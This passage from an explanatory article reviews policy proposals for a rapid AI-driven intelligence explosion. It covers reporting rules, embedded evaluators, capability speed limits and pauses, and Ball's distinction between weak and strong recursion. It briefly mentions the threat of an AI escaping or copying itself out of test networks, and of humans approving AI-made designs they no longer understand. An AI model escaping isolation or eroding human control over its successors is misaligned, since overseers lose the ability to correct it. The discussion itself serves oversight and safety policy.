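The opposite mistake is also possible. If engineers measure a system by how long it works between failures, the figure becomes infinite when the system stops failing, even if its tasks are narrow. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

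Most of the useful data exist only inside the companies, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues point out that research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. Outsiders can still get some warnings from other sources. According to policy writer Dean Ball's blog, Hyperdimensional, Anthropic told potential investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic, AI-driven acceleration, a few days before METR's report came out.

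Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on automation, the pace of progress and incidents involving internal systems. They also suggest that independent evaluators could test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power stations. The paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so support for sharing this evidence comes partly from people with the best access to it.

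Reports would also have to be frequent. If each round took a week and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow about 8,000-fold between quarterly reports. A permanent evaluator could raise the alarm sooner, but that would help only if somebody had the authority to act on it.

### Limits agreed in advance

Because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their responses now and activate them as evidence arrives. Their options include:

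- conditions that a company must meet before it continues, such as good monitoring of its automated research or a limit on how much an AI's capabilities may rise in a given period;
- ways to pause particular AI research work in a data centre;
- isolated networks for some tests, so that an AI can't escape or copy itself elsewhere;
- international agreements on the pace of progress, with tools to check that everyone complies;
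- emergency plans, and war games to practise them.

Ord mentions similar possibilities, including monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

Neither paper gives a figure for a speed limit, but we can sketch how one might work. The best models now gain about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A limit of 4 points a month would allow three times that pace. A thousandfold rise in training efficiency would bring a gain of about 45 points, which would take at least 11 months under that limit. But the limit would stop an overnight takeoff only if the company tested each new version before letting it join the research, the test captured the abilities that matter, and the company could halt the work at once.

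Another approach is to make the response faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments find safe ways to use AI in policymaking.

Limits and pauses also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one, and that delay would postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

### Could fear of self-improvement do harm?

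Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that alarm about self-improvement will lead to harmful bans. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it. Smiths used iron tools to produce more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, which as far as anyone knows has never happened, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor.

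In Hyperdimensional, Ball accepts METR's report as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks. He fears that policymakers will treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, ban progress in fields such as biomedicine, and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. Companies also use AI to monitor other AI systems and to do safety research, so a broad ban could make AI less safe.

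The distinction is useful, but even weak recursion could bring a rapid takeoff. Ball thinks it could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and increase the risks in fields such as chemistry and biomedicine. He therefore supports embedded evaluators, public reports of worrying incidents, strong security and independent audits. Chan and colleagues largely agree with him on these points, and they don't propose a general ban on using AI in AI research either. But they are more open than he is to slowing that research while people are still in charge of it.

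Ball also supports laws to keep people in control of how AI companies develop new systems, "not just in name but in actual fact". A strict law of this kind would make an overnight takeoff much harder. If people took a day to examine each new design, twenty doublings would take at least 20 days. The law would be hard to enforce, because weak recursion can turn into strong recursion gradually. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose expertise as they do less of the research. They might then keep approving every design without understanding it any more.
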